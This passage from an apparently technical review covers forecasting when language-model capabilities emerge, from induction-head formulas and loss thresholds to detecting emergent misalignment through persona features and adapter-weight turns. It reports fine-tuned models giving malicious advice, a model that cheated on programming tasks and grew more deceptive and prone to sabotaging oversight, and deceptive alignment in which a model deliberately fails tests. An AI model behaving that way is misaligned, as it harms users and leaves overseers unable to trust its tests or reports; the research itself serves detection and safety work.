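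The missing-parts result also seems hard to reconcile with the clock. Once the previous-token head exists, the induction circuit lacks one part, just as the previous-token head did at the start. If only missing parts matter and the other terms are equal, the wait for each should be about the same. Induction would then form about twice as late as the previous-token head, not 1.24 times as late.

Dong acknowledges several other gaps. The derivation needs an assumption about how training explores possible weights that nobody has proved for transformers. Direct measurements covered only two to four parts, a range over which exponential, power-law and straight-line fits were almost equally good. Dong also withdrew some of those measurements after finding that, for three or more parts, the networks had solved the task with a two-part shortcut. A second circuit, with four parts and a ratio of about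 2.1, fits the same β, but Dong made that comparison afterwards and does not count it as a forecast. For a new capability, a forecaster would therefore have to measure the ratio in earlier runs instead of calculating it from the number of parts.

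## Comparing with forecasts that do not look inside the model

Developers can use earlier runs of a recipe to estimate roughly when induction heads will form, long before Howe's internal measure gives a warning. They may not need earlier runs of the same recipe, because two of its settings predict most of the variation in when induction heads form. Researchers have also forecast other abilities from the training loss, from the rare successes of small models and from fine-tuning. An internal measure is worth the extra work only if it improves on these forecasts.

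### Predicting induction from the recipe

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, give a formula for the training step U at which induction heads begin to form:

U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

B is the batch size in sequences and C is the context length in tokens. They fitted the formula to 35 models with 50 million to about 7 billion parameters, including six Pythia models and 29 that they trained themselves. Model size had no significant effect, so they left it out of the formula.

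According to the formula, doubling the batch size reduces the number of steps by about 23%, but each step processes twice as many tokens, so the model needs about 55% more text. Doubling the context length also reduces the number of steps, by about 35%. This seems to contradict Muşat and colleagues, whose simplified model takes four times as long when the context doubles. Aoyama and colleagues discuss a similar conflict with another study. They suggest that a longer context makes the right earlier token harder to find, but in ordinary text also provides more tokens per step and more repetition to learn from.

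Pythia was trained with B = 1,024 and C = 2,048. The two powers are about 13 and 113, and e^13.26 is about 574,000, so the formula gives 574,000/(13 × 113) ≈ 391 steps. At 2.1 million tokens per step, this is 0.82 billion tokens. The table compares this date with dates for the event obtained in other ways.

| Event in Pythia models | Training tokens |
|---|---|
| Start of the rise, according to the formula | 0.82 billion |
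| Last public checkpoint without induction (score 0.019) | 1.07 billion |
| Score of 0.5, interpolated between checkpoints | About 1.5 billion |
| First public checkpoint with induction (score 0.93) | About 2.1 billion |
| Xu's milestone for the circuit in Pythia-1B | About 6 billion |

Much of the difference comes from how researchers define the event. Aoyama and colleagues fit three straight segments to each model's prefix-matching curve and take the point where the first two meet as the start of the rise. Even by that definition, the formula's prediction for Pythia seems to be at least a fifth too early, because the prefix-matching score had hardly moved by 1.07 billion tokens. When they refitted the formula to a behavioural test, accuracy at completing repeated sequences, it predicted about 0.95 billion tokens, which is still too early.

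Predicted and observed dates had a correlation of 0.986 when measured in tokens. This somewhat overstates the formula's accuracy, because converting steps to tokens multiplies both dates by B × C, which varied by a factor of about 4,000 between models. In a harder test, Aoyama and colleagues repeatedly fitted the formula to 28 models and predicted the number of steps for the other seven, explaining between 77% and 93% of the variation. All six Pythia models share one batch size and context length, so the evidence above 350 million parameters comes from only one combination.

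The seed mattered much less than the recipe. Aoyama and colleagues trained models with six recipes, using three seeds for each. The standard deviation between seeds was about 2% to 16% of the number of steps, while the slowest recipe took 25 times as many steps as the fastest.

The formula predicts when induction heads will form, but not whether they will. For a batch of 16 sequences and a context of 16 tokens, it predicts that they will form after about 9 million tokens of training. Aoyama and colleagues trained a model with these settings on a billion tokens, and it never formed induction heads. They had excluded runs like this when fitting the formula.

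They found that the training text itself helps to predict whether the heads form. They generated text with controlled amounts of repetition and trained 60 small models on it. Frequency was the share of tokens that had already occurred in the context, and reliability was how often the same token followed as before. Induction heads formed roughly when

reliability > 0.156 / frequency^0.378

If a tenth of the tokens are repeats, for example, the same token must follow at least 37% of the time, compared with 20% if half are repeats. A developer could measure both quantities before training. However, the researchers fitted the boundary to the same 60 models, which had two layers and a context of 64 tokens.

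The formula also has no term for the learning rate, so a forecast from batch size and context length alone would not change if the learning rate did. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, halving the learning rate more than doubled the time between the internal alarm and induction.

### Loss thresholds

For abilities that appear later in training, the loss may be a better guide than the recipe. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. Scores on MMLU, C-Eval and two sets of mathematical word problems stayed at chance until the training loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise. The threshold was about the same for models of different sizes. On eight other datasets, which the researchers consider easier, scores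 improved from the start.

A developer can combine such a threshold with a scaling law, a formula for how the loss falls as models grow. With a fixed amount of training text, Du and colleagues use

L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α

where N is the number of parameters, L∞ is the loss that no model can avoid, and N₀ and α are constants. Suppose a model with 1 billion parameters has a loss of 2.7, L∞ is 1.7 and α is 0.3. To reach 2.2, a larger model must halve the avoidable part of the loss, which takes 2^(1/0.3) ≈ 10 times as many parameters. If the threshold were 2.1 instead, it would take about 21 times as many. A small error in the threshold can therefore cause a large error in the forecast.

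The main difficulty is finding the threshold. Du and colleagues located it by training models that crossed it, and they conclude that extrapolating the scores of models below it cannot predict every ability. The method could predict when the next model will gain a known ability, but it gives no threshold for an ability that no model has yet shown.

The threshold also depends on the training data. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Mayilvahanan and colleagues in which loss continued to correspond to capability when the model size, architecture or even tokenizer changed, as long as the training data stayed the same. If a developer changes the mixture of training text, an old threshold may no longer apply.

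### Counting rare successes

A small model that seems to lack an ability may still succeed once in many thousands of attempts. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, measure such rare successes with a method called PassUntil. They generate answers to a question until r of them pass the test, then estimate the success rate as r divided by the number of attempts. They set r to 1 or 2 and make at most about 100,000 attempts, so they can detect success rates of around 1 in 100,000, which a normal test would record as zero.

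To extrapolate these rates, they assume that the loss on each token of the correct answer falls with model size at the same rate, and that a good enough model would always succeed. The success rate P then follows

P = exp(−c × N^(−α))

where c and α are constants for the task. Each time the model grows by a given factor, −ln P shrinks by a fixed proportion. In the illustration below, the first two rows are measurements and the others follow from them.

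| Parameters | −ln P | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 billion | 11.5 | 0.001% |
| 0.4 billion | 6.9 | 0.1% |
| 1.6 billion | 4.1 | 1.6% |
| 6.4 billion | 2.5 | 8.3% |

Hu and colleagues used this approach to predict how well a model with 2.4 billion parameters would write code, before they trained it. The prediction was off by only 0.05%, but it was a short extrapolation. The smaller models included one with 1.5 billion parameters, and because the amount of training text grew in proportion to model size, the larger model needed only about 2.6 times as much compute as that one.

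On some tasks, performance improved faster with size than the formula allows. Hu and colleagues call this accelerated emergence, and suggest that it may happen because a model contains several circuits for the same task. Forecasts from small models would be too low for these tasks. If their explanation is right, measuring those circuits might show when to distrust the extrapolation, but they inferred the explanation from the shape of the performance curves.

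PassUntil needs a test that guessing almost never passes. A model with no ability answers a four-option question correctly a quarter of the time, which hides any small improvement, so PassUntil can't replace a loss threshold on MMLU. It also needs a way to check very large numbers of answers, which is easier when the answers are computer programs than when they are research plans.

### Bringing the transition forward by fine-tuning

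Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found a way to estimate a threshold before any model has crossed it. When they fine-tuned models on a task, the models began to improve at a higher pretraining loss, which means earlier in training or at a smaller size. More fine-tuning data brought the transition further forward. They described performance as

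performance = A × max(E(D) − L, 0) + b

where L is the pretraining loss, b is the level of guessing, A is the slope after the transition, and E(D) is the loss at which improvement begins after fine-tuning on D examples. The threshold follows

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

with constants k, α and C. The researchers fine-tuned a series of checkpoints on different amounts of data, fitted this curve, and extrapolated it down to the handful of examples that a normal prompt contains. The result is a forecast for a model without fine-tuning.

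They fitted the curves to checkpoints of a model with 3 billion parameters, then compared the forecasts with results from models with 7 and 13 billion. On all four benchmarks, the predicted loss was within 0.1 nats of the observed threshold. They then discarded the later checkpoints to see how far ahead the method still worked:

| Benchmark | Subject | Furthest successful forecast |
|---|---|---|
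| MMLU | Examination questions | 4.3 times the compute |
| GSM8K | Mathematical word problems | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | Grammatical acceptability | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | Common-sense questions | 1.9 times |

These are best cases, because Snell and colleagues count the earliest forecast that turned out to be right, and on GSM8K a later one failed. A developer would not know in advance which forecast to trust. Three of the GSM8K checkpoints in the main test had technically passed the threshold, although their scores were still below 3%, and the method worked without them.

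An error of 0.1 nats can also change the predicted model size by a factor of more than two. Snell and colleagues applied the method to Llama 2, whose largest version, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16% of APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. They predicted that the ability would appear at a loss 0.15 nats lower. On Llama 2's scaling law, reaching that loss would take about 325 billion parameters, with an uncertainty range of 250 to 500 billion. They could not check this forecast because no larger version of Llama 2 existed.

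Another experiment compared two series of OpenLLaMA models that differed only in their training text, measuring the loss of both on the same separate text so that the values were comparable. The second series still gained its ability on MMLU at a higher loss, as the fine-tuning method had correctly predicted from small checkpoints. Measuring loss on the same text therefore doesn't give one threshold for all models, but fine-tuning can help estimate a new one.

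Snell and colleagues don't know why fine-tuning shifts the threshold. Fine-tuning might speed up a change inside the model or reveal an ability that is already there. The method also needs training examples for the ability being predicted, and they expect it to work less well for tasks that combine many skills, such as those given to autonomous agents.

### Extrapolating from public models

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, 2024) uses about 100 public models instead of training a new series. The method assumes that a few underlying capabilities account for performance across many benchmarks. Model families can differ in how efficiently they turn compute into these capabilities, but the method assumes that the capabilities relate to performance on a given task in the same way for every family.

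Ruan reports that several abilities described as emergent then follow a smooth S-shaped curve that can be predicted from small models alone. Scores on simpler benchmarks also predicted GPT-4's performance on agent tasks, where a model takes actions over several steps. This result was retrospective, since GPT-4 already existed. The method takes little compute, but it relies on new models resembling those already in the collection.

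### How often such extrapolations fail

Successful examples give little idea of how often a method will work on a new task. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) analysed existing data on forecasting task performance from the loss of smaller models. A linear scaling law (a straight line after a suitable transformation of the scores) fitted closely in only 39% of cases. Apparently harmless changes to the experiment could completely alter the trend.

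The 39% figure is not the success rate of all the methods above, because a task that stays flat until a loss threshold would count against a linear law, but a developer who knew the threshold could still predict performance on it. The sensitivity to small changes is a broader problem, because a trend measured in one experiment may not hold in the next. *Small-Scale Experiments* adds that performance on some tasks falls as models grow, or falls and then rises.

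How far ahead a forecast can reach depends heavily on whether smaller models already show the ability. Snell and colleagues point out that OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's capabilities from models trained with a thousandth of the compute, but those models already performed better than chance. When an ability was not yet visible in ordinary tests, Snell and colleagues' own method could predict it only up to about a fourfold increase in compute.

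### What an internal measure could add

The recipe formula predicts when induction will appear before training even starts. An internal measure can't predict that early, but it could correct the formula's prediction during a run. Howe's final rule still worked at a new learning rate, which the formula doesn't include. Nobody appears to have compared the two methods' predictions on the same new recipes. Such a comparison should also include a formula with a learning rate term, since developers know the learning rate before training too.

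The evidence for an internal measure is better when the comparison is with signals from the training run itself. In Howe's small models, the previous-token head gave far more warning than the loss, which gave a median of only 50 steps. This result covers only one capability.

A formula based on the training recipe predicts the same transition time for every random seed. Howe's alarm distinguished early runs from late ones, which is direct evidence that an internal measure can add information about differences between runs. That information had limited practical value here because the runs differed little in timing.

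The seed matters much more on the tasks that Zhao and colleagues studied, where models of the same size either succeed or fail entirely. An internal measure that identified the successful runs early would improve forecasts a great deal, but no published study has tested one on this problem. It would also have to outperform sampling many answers at each checkpoint, which might detect the successful runs from their first rare correct answers.

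Every method above requires someone to name the ability and measure it, so none can forecast an ability that no test covers. Barez and colleagues argue that safety measures based on behaviour are not robust to failures such as deceptive alignment, where a model only appears to share its developers' goals. If a model deliberately failed a test, a forecast based on its success rate could also be wrong. These limits are good reasons to look for warning signs inside the model.

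There is no evidence yet that an internal measure can forecast an ability that nobody was looking for. Howe's forecasts depend on a known precursor, and Howe acknowledges that most capabilities of concern don't have one. The local learning coefficient can be measured without specifying an ability, but nobody has yet shown that it can predict a transition.

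## Carrying a measure to new seeds, recipes and larger models

Developers would probably calibrate an internal measure on small runs and then use it on a large run with a new seed and a different recipe. The new seed alone might be a problem, because some researchers think chance partly determines whether and when a model gains an ability.

### Chance between runs

The most detailed evidence for the role of chance comes from *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 seeds at each model size. At many sizes, the runs split into a group that could add the longer numbers and a group that largely failed. The split remained when the researchers replaced exact match with a continuous score based on the highest loss on any token of the answer.

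As the models grew, the most common result jumped from failure to success, but the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually. A jump in a single series of models can therefore depend on luck. Suppose the chance of success rises steadily over five sizes and a researcher trains one model at each:

| Model size | Chance that a run succeeds | Chance that this is the first size to succeed |
|---|---|---|
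| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 30% | 27% |
| 3 | 50% | 32% |
| 4 | 70% | 22% |
| 5 | 90% | 9% |

The ability is most likely to appear first at the third size, but about two times in three it appears at another size or not at all.

Zhao and colleagues also found a lower limit on model size, which they call the minimum capacity. One-layer models never learned to add the longer numbers, however wide they were. Successful runs first appeared at three layers when the researchers varied depth, and at two attention heads per layer when they varied width. The minimum capacity was well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

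Training large language models from hundreds of seeds would cost too much, so one study simulated it with 80 copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters. Each copy had different random weights in the last attention layer and the output layer. The study then continued training the copies on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When these questions made up 10% of the data, some copies scored near zero because they did not answer in the required format, while others scored 25% (the level of guessing) or more. At 5%, most copies failed. Above 20%, all of them scored around 25% or better, as did all copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model at 10%.

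So many copies succeeded by learning the answer format rather than the subject matter. The two groups also appeared in the loss on the answers, so accuracy scoring did not create them. But the distribution of loss on the training text across the 80 copies had a single smooth peak, so a developer watching only that loss would have had no obvious sign that the runs were dividing into two groups.

In another experiment, models learned to turn statements into questions. The training examples fitted both the real grammatical rule and a simpler one based on word order. Most six-layer models learned the grammatical rule and scored 100% on sentences that distinguished the two, but some learned the simpler rule and scored 0%. Three-layer models mostly scored around 70%, because they applied neither rule consistently. Someone calibrating a measure on the three-layer models would have seen few examples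 of either outcome.

### Scattered dates in Pythia models

Chance also affects when an ability appears during training. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani and colleagues traced ten seeds at each of five Pythia sizes. For each task, they used one prompt and looked for the first checkpoint where the model's most likely next token was correct.

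One task was to finish copying a string that had already appeared in the prompt. Some of the smaller models never succeeded, while all ten seeds did at both 160 million and 410 million parameters. When models succeeded during training varied widely, but larger models succeeded earlier on average. The researchers saw the same trend when models had to repeat part of a word, continue a numbered list or identify an indirect object. In the last task, the model reads "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary".

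The probability of the correct token also jumped between neighbouring checkpoints, so scoring only the top choice does not fully explain the suddenness. Using one prompt adds noise, though. Baherwani and colleagues found that different examples of the same task became solvable at different times within a single model, so some of the scatter may reflect the prompt instead of the underlying ability.

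Averages over many questions look much more regular. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) studied ten seeds at each of the same five sizes and found that benchmark accuracy developed similarly across seeds. Only two of the 50 runs were outliers, both at 410 million parameters. However, individual answers matched only moderately between seeds, scoring about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. Forecasting a single narrow skill may require much more information about the particular run than forecasting a benchmark average, which may require almost none.

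### Moving attention patterns to an earlier checkpoint

To find out what changes when an ability appears, Baherwani and colleagues transplanted attention patterns between checkpoints. An attention head's output is the product

output = S × V

where S contains the attention weights, which determine how much the head takes from each position, and V contains the information available at each position. The experiment had four steps:

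1. They gave the same prompt to the first checkpoint that solved the task and to the checkpoint just before it.
2. In the earlier checkpoint, they replaced one head's S with the later checkpoint's version, S′, and left V unchanged. The head's output became S′ × V.
3. They measured how much this raised the probability of the correct token, repeated the test for every head, and kept the 16 heads with the largest effect.
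4. They replaced the attention patterns of these heads together.

They excluded heads that had only shifted attention towards the first token, which often happens regardless of the task. Transplanting the remaining patterns recovered most of the improvement, and using more heads recovered more. For copying, the important heads included one that attended to the previous token and another that attended to the token to be copied.

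The earlier checkpoint could therefore already use the relevant information once its heads attended to the right positions. The bottleneck was learning where to attend. Experiments on artificial tasks support this conclusion. In one, a transformer made almost no progress in 10,000 steps, but converged in under 1,000 when the researchers added a bonus to the correct attention positions throughout training.

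The transplant is limited evidence because the later model computed the patterns on the test prompt itself. If the answer is a token to be copied, a pattern that points to that token supplies much of the answer. The experiment also requires a checkpoint that already has the ability. It gives a reason to measure attention patterns, but it doesn't show that they change before the ability appears, since both appeared between the same two checkpoints.

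### Warning within a run

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* argues that the point at which an ability appears can vary randomly across seeds and still be predictable within a run. All of its runs used the same recipe, but the previous-token head distinguished those that gained the ability early from those that gained it late.

This reply is convincing for induction in small models, but every unblocked run in that experiment learned induction, and at similar times. The harder cases are abilities that some seeds fail to learn, or take many times as long as others to learn. If the last step towards such an ability were pure chance, no earlier measurement could distinguish a run about to succeed from one that would fail.

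To test whether an internal measure predicts which runs will gain a given ability, researchers would need many runs of one recipe, some that succeed and some that fail. They would record the measure before any run had succeeded, then check whether it predicted the outcomes better than the overall success rate. If 60% of seeds succeed, for example, always predicting success is already right 60% of the time.

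Howe argues that public checkpoints cannot be used for such tests because each recipe has only one run. The PolyPythias collection provides multiple runs for models of up to 410 million parameters. It has too few early checkpoints to date induction precisely, but researchers could use it to study copying, which some seeds learn much later and others never learn. They could check whether attention patterns at an early step distinguish the two groups. For the MMLU format and the grammatical rule, Zhao and colleagues compared the models' results, not their internal structure, so it remains unknown whether internal measures could predict those results.

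### Why model size seems to matter in some studies

Aoyama and colleagues found that model size has no significant effect on when induction heads form, which seems to conflict with abilities appearing earlier in larger Pythia models. A study by Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, helps to explain the difference. They followed four simple abilities in Pythia models and found that extra size speeds up learning only to a point. Models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters were the fastest to learn to identify indirect objects, while those with 6.9 and 12 billion learned at about the same pace as the 160-million-parameter model.

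| Study | Parameters | What the researchers dated | Effect of size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baherwani and colleagues | 14 million to 410 million | First correct top token on one prompt | Larger models earlier on average |
| Tigges and colleagues | 70 million to 12 billion | Growth of a continuous score on each task | Faster up to a point, then no faster or slower |
| Aoyama and colleagues | 50 million to 7 billion | Start of the rise in prefix matching | No significant effect |

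Baherwani and colleagues studied mostly very small models, where extra size still helps. They also studied harder tasks than induction. Copying a string needs at least two kinds of attention head to work together on a long prompt, and identifying an indirect object needs several more.

Comparisons between models also depend on how the event is defined. Aoyama and colleagues dated the start of a rise, while Baherwani and colleagues dated the point at which the correct token overtook all others. Suppose the correct token's score begins to rise at step 1,000 in both a larger and a smaller model, and must gain 4 units to become the top choice. If it gains 2 units per thousand steps in the larger model and 0.5 in the smaller, it becomes the top choice at step 3,000 in the larger model and step 9,000 in the smaller.

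Aoyama and colleagues found a similar separation when they changed the training text. More repetition made the prefix-matching score rise more steeply but had no significant effect on when the rise began. If model size works the same way, all three results can be right, but nobody has yet confirmed this by measuring both events in the same runs.

A measure's lead time may change with model size even if the measure itself does not. If the precursor forms at the same step in every model but larger models finish developing the ability sooner, a lead time calibrated on small models will be too long for large ones.

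### Whether circuits keep their form

A measure defined on a small model can carry over only if larger models build a similar circuit. Tigges and colleagues tested this most directly for indirect objects, where the circuit works in three stages:

1. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice.
2. Others pass this on, so that later heads attend to "Mary" instead.
3. Name-mover heads copy "Mary", while copy-suppression heads lower the score of "John".

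In models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, each stage of the circuit generally accounted for more than 50% of the model's performance, compared with everything else that could have had the same effect, and the last stage accounted for more than 70%. These shares stayed fairly stable through the rest of training once the circuit had formed. Name-mover heads appeared at 2 to 8 billion tokens in models of different sizes, as the ability emerged or just before.

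The heads that filled these roles kept changing. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and stopped being one at about 30 billion, but the model's performance held up. That model's circuit also lacked one type of head that larger models used to detect repeated names. Xu reports that six 51-million-parameter models trained from different seeds differed in which heads implemented the same capability. Even within one 410-million-parameter model, the heads that mattered for two examples of the copying task overlapped by only 23% on average, compared with 5% expected by chance.

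To work on other models, a measure therefore has to be defined by a role, such as attending to the previous token, and every head has to be checked for that role. The threshold may still need to change with model size. Tigges and colleagues found that larger models use more components for the same task, so a sum over heads would tend to grow even if the ability did not. Using only the strongest head's score would give more false signals in models with more heads if the threshold stayed fixed. If each head independently had a 0.1% chance of passing the threshold by accident, at least one would pass in 1.6% of models with 16 heads and in 64% of models with 1,024.

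Small models can also lose structures they have formed. In the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, Howe found that the induction score fell from 0.93 to 0.36 by 67 billion training tokens. A developer who calibrated a measure on that model's final checkpoint would underestimate how strong the circuit had been when the ability appeared.

Representations in general seem to develop more uniformly. Van der Wal and colleagues trained probes for seven linguistic properties, including parts of speech and sentiment, and compared how the results changed during training. The curves for different model sizes had average correlations of 0.94 to 0.99. But all the models had the same training data and similar learning-rate schedules, and one of the three measures roughly followed that schedule. Such broad similarity is of little help in predicting whether a specific transition will happen at the same time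 across models.

### From small models to a larger one

Van der Wal and colleagues also tried to carry an internal measure across sizes. They calculated statistics of the weights at each checkpoint, such as norm and variance, and fitted a hidden Markov model that assigned each checkpoint to one of five states. A run that moved through the states in order was usually stable. The two outlier runs entered a state too early and later returned to a previous one.

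They fitted these states on smaller models, used them to label the checkpoints of the ten 410-million-parameter runs, and counted how many checkpoints of each run fell in each state. A regression on these counts explained 96% to 97% of the variation in the runs' final benchmark scores when the states came from models with 31, 70 or 160 million parameters, but 18% when they came from the 14-million-parameter models.

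Only the definition of the states came from the smaller models. The regression used the final scores of the same ten large runs that it explained, so these figures do not show that small models can predict the scores of larger ones. The five counts always add up to the number of checkpoints, so only four are independent. Four counts with no connection to performance would on average explain about 44% of the variation in ten runs. The two outliers also contributed most of the variation. At the other four sizes, which had no outliers, states fitted on the same models explained between 3% and 75% of the variation.

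The method would also be hard to use on a single large run. The researchers rescaled each statistic using the other seeds of the same model size, which a developer with one run doesn't have. The outlier runs began showing unusual behavior long before their scores fell, but reliable predictions required at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps. The method also detected unstable training rather than an approaching new ability.

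Other internal measures have worked on somewhat larger models only when researchers could take readings during the larger run. Howe's multiplier and Dong's clock both require knowing when the precursor forms in that run, so researchers cannot use either to make predictions about a model that does not yet exist.

To predict a capability transition in a larger model, researchers would have to measure the same structure at several sizes, fit a law for how it changes, and commit to a forecast for the next size. They would also need enough seeds to estimate the chance of success. If five of ten runs succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is about 19% to 81%, which is too wide to support a long extrapolation.

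Models below the minimum capacity all have a success rate of zero, so there is no trend to extrapolate. The features that Sawmya and colleagues tracked posed a similar problem, since most of them appeared between one model size and the next. Partial circuits might supply the missing information if they appear in models too small to form the complete circuit. But a one-layer transformer could form a previous-token head, which is one part of the induction circuit, and never learn induction. Measuring that head would not show whether or when a model ten times larger would form the rest of the circuit.

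## Predicting transitions during fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

The model already exists before post-training begins, so developers can examine its internals and don't have to extrapolate from smaller models to predict what the training will do. They can also compare every later checkpoint with that starting point. Post-training runs are much shorter than pretraining, which makes it more practical to repeat them with different seeds or data but leaves less time to react to a warning.

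Much of what a deployed model can do takes shape during post-training, including the long chains of reasoning that models learn through reinforcement learning. Post-training can also change a model's behaviour in ways its developers did not intend, and the best-studied example is emergent misalignment.

### Emergent misalignment

In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and the model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the same effect after fine-tuning on incorrect advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. After training on the car advice, GPT-4o answered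 a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

Emergent misalignment is a change in a model's disposition rather than its ability. Wang and colleagues made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers by amplifying a single internal feature, so the model could already produce them. To predict this change, a researcher has to notice an existing tendency growing stronger. A new ability may depend on structure the model has never had, which could be harder to find in advance. The methods for defining the event, measuring lead time and counting false alarms are the same in both cases.

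The usual order parameter is the share of a model's answers that another model judges to be misaligned. For example, in *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) asked eight harmless questions 50 times each. They counted an answer as misaligned if the judge scored it below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. A model that gives a misaligned answer 0.5% of the time would score zero in about 13% of tests of 400 answers. The cutoffs can also make a gradual decline in the judge's ratings look sudden.

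In *Decomposing Behavioral Phase Transitions in LLMs*, Arnold and Lörch (2025) let researchers build order parameters by describing the property they want to track in plain language. They found that behaviour changed later than the peak in the gradient norm suggests. The gradient norm measures how strongly the training examples push on the weights at each step. Developers can easily log it, so a peak that reliably came before misalignment would be a useful early warning.

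### A turn in the path of the weights

Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the transition in the weights themselves. They used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights W and trains only a small addition, called an adapter:

W′ = W + s × B × A

Here s is a fixed scale. In the simplest version, B is a single column of numbers and A a single row, so a researcher can follow each as one vector v through training. Turner and colleagues reported a sharp transition between aligned and misaligned behaviour and linked it to a sudden turn in the path of these vectors. The measure of the turn compares the directions from step t back to step t − 5 and forward to step t + 5:

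c(t) = cosine of the angle between v(t − 5) − v(t) and v(t + 5) − v(t)

If the vector moves in a straight line, the two directions are opposite and c is −1. A right-angled turn gives 0 and a complete reversal gives 1. Because the formula uses step t + 5, it cannot detect a turn until five steps later.

Rao and colleagues repeated this experiment on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They trained it on bad financial advice, then on good advice, then on bad advice again. In the first phase, c spiked at about step 200, but the spike did not coincide with the rise in misalignment. In the later phases, c rose and fell repeatedly whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. The gradient norm had only one clear peak, near step 200, which they considered spurious.

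That is a serious problem for using either signal as an alarm. The comparison is weakened, however, because the spike comes from the model with the simplest adapter and the misalignment scores come from a version with larger adapters. Both versions reportedly show similar oscillations.

They also found that the training data could produce a misleading change in behaviour. At first, about 40 examples of good advice seemed to realign the model, which stayed aligned even when they trained it on bad advice again. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and once the researchers matched the lengths, they could misalign the model again. A predictor fitted to the first experiment might have learned to detect a change in answer length.

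### Persona features

Wang and colleagues looked for emergent misalignment in GPT-4o's activations instead of its weights. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on text from pretraining, then used it to compare the model before and after fine-tuning:

1. They measured how much each feature's average activation changed on 44 test prompts.
2. They kept the 1,000 features that increased most.
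3. They added each feature's direction to the activations of the original model and subtracted it from those of misaligned models.
4. They selected the ten features that most increased misalignment when added and reduced it when subtracted.

The strongest feature, named the "toxic persona" feature, responded to quotations from morally questionable characters. Several others related to sarcasm. In the main comparison, the increase in the toxic persona feature's activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones.

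They fine-tuned GPT-4o on different mixtures of good and bad examples, always 6,000 in total, to see whether the feature changed before behaviour did. When 5% of the examples were bad, the feature was already substantially more active, but the misalignment score was still 0%. Misalignment became visible at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code. OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4o's size, but it is much larger than most models in which researchers have looked for early internal signs.

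The lead is measured in the share of bad data, not in training steps, because each mixture was a separate fine-tuning run. The run with 5% bad data finished without measurable misalignment, so an alarm in that run would count as false by the usual definition. It could still warn a developer that something is wrong with the data or that more of the same data would be dangerous. The result doesn't show that the feature is more sensitive than behavioural tests, because a test with many more answers might have found rare misaligned ones at 5%.

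Whether an alarm counts as false also depends on which behaviours the test covers. The toxic persona feature became more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks, although this model scored 0% on the main misalignment test. Wider tests showed that the model had become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

Wang and colleagues chose the ten features using models they already knew were misaligned. They also tried ranking features by how much they changed on the fine-tuning data, without using the test prompts. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features still ranked in the top 100. A person reading descriptions of those 100 features might have suspected a problem, but the researchers needed a test for the behaviour to confirm which ones mattered.

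If fine-tuning amplifies a persona that already exists, researchers should be able to find it in the base model. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) supports this. The study extracted persona vectors, which are directions in the activations associated with character traits, from pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B and added them to the finished model's activations. Vectors from early in pretraining still changed how strongly the finished model expressed the corresponding traits. Since such a direction may be present throughout post-training, a developer looking for warning signs would have to track how active it is, not just whether it exists.

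The base model's activations may also help predict which questions will produce bad answers after fine-tuning. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, recorded the activations of 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models on each test question before fine-tuning. A regression on these activations explained 20% to 50% of the variation between questions in alignment scores after fine-tuning. By comparison, the pretrained model's scores on the questions had an average correlation of about 0.30 with the later scores, which corresponds to roughly 9% of the variation.

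However, the regression was fitted to the fine-tuned model's scores on other questions, so a developer would have to fine-tune and test the model before using the regression. It also predicts on which questions misalignment will be worst, but not when misalignment will appear. The loss on the fine-tuning data was a simpler signal of the overall level of misalignment, which in most cases increased as the loss fell.

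Reinforcement learning can also cause emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, for giving incorrect answers, and it became more misaligned as training continued. Mentions of an alternative persona were more common in the written reasoning of models trained this way than in that of the original model. A developer could look for such mentions without examining activations, but the study compared finished models with the original, so it did not establish whether the mentions came before the misaligned answers.

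### Transitions in reasoning training

Developers often use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards to teach a model to reason. The model writes out a solution, and a program gives it a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Hu, Cai and colleagues (2025) claim in *Emergent Slow Thinking in LLMs as Inverse Tree Freezing* that reasoning emerges in this training through a process like freezing.

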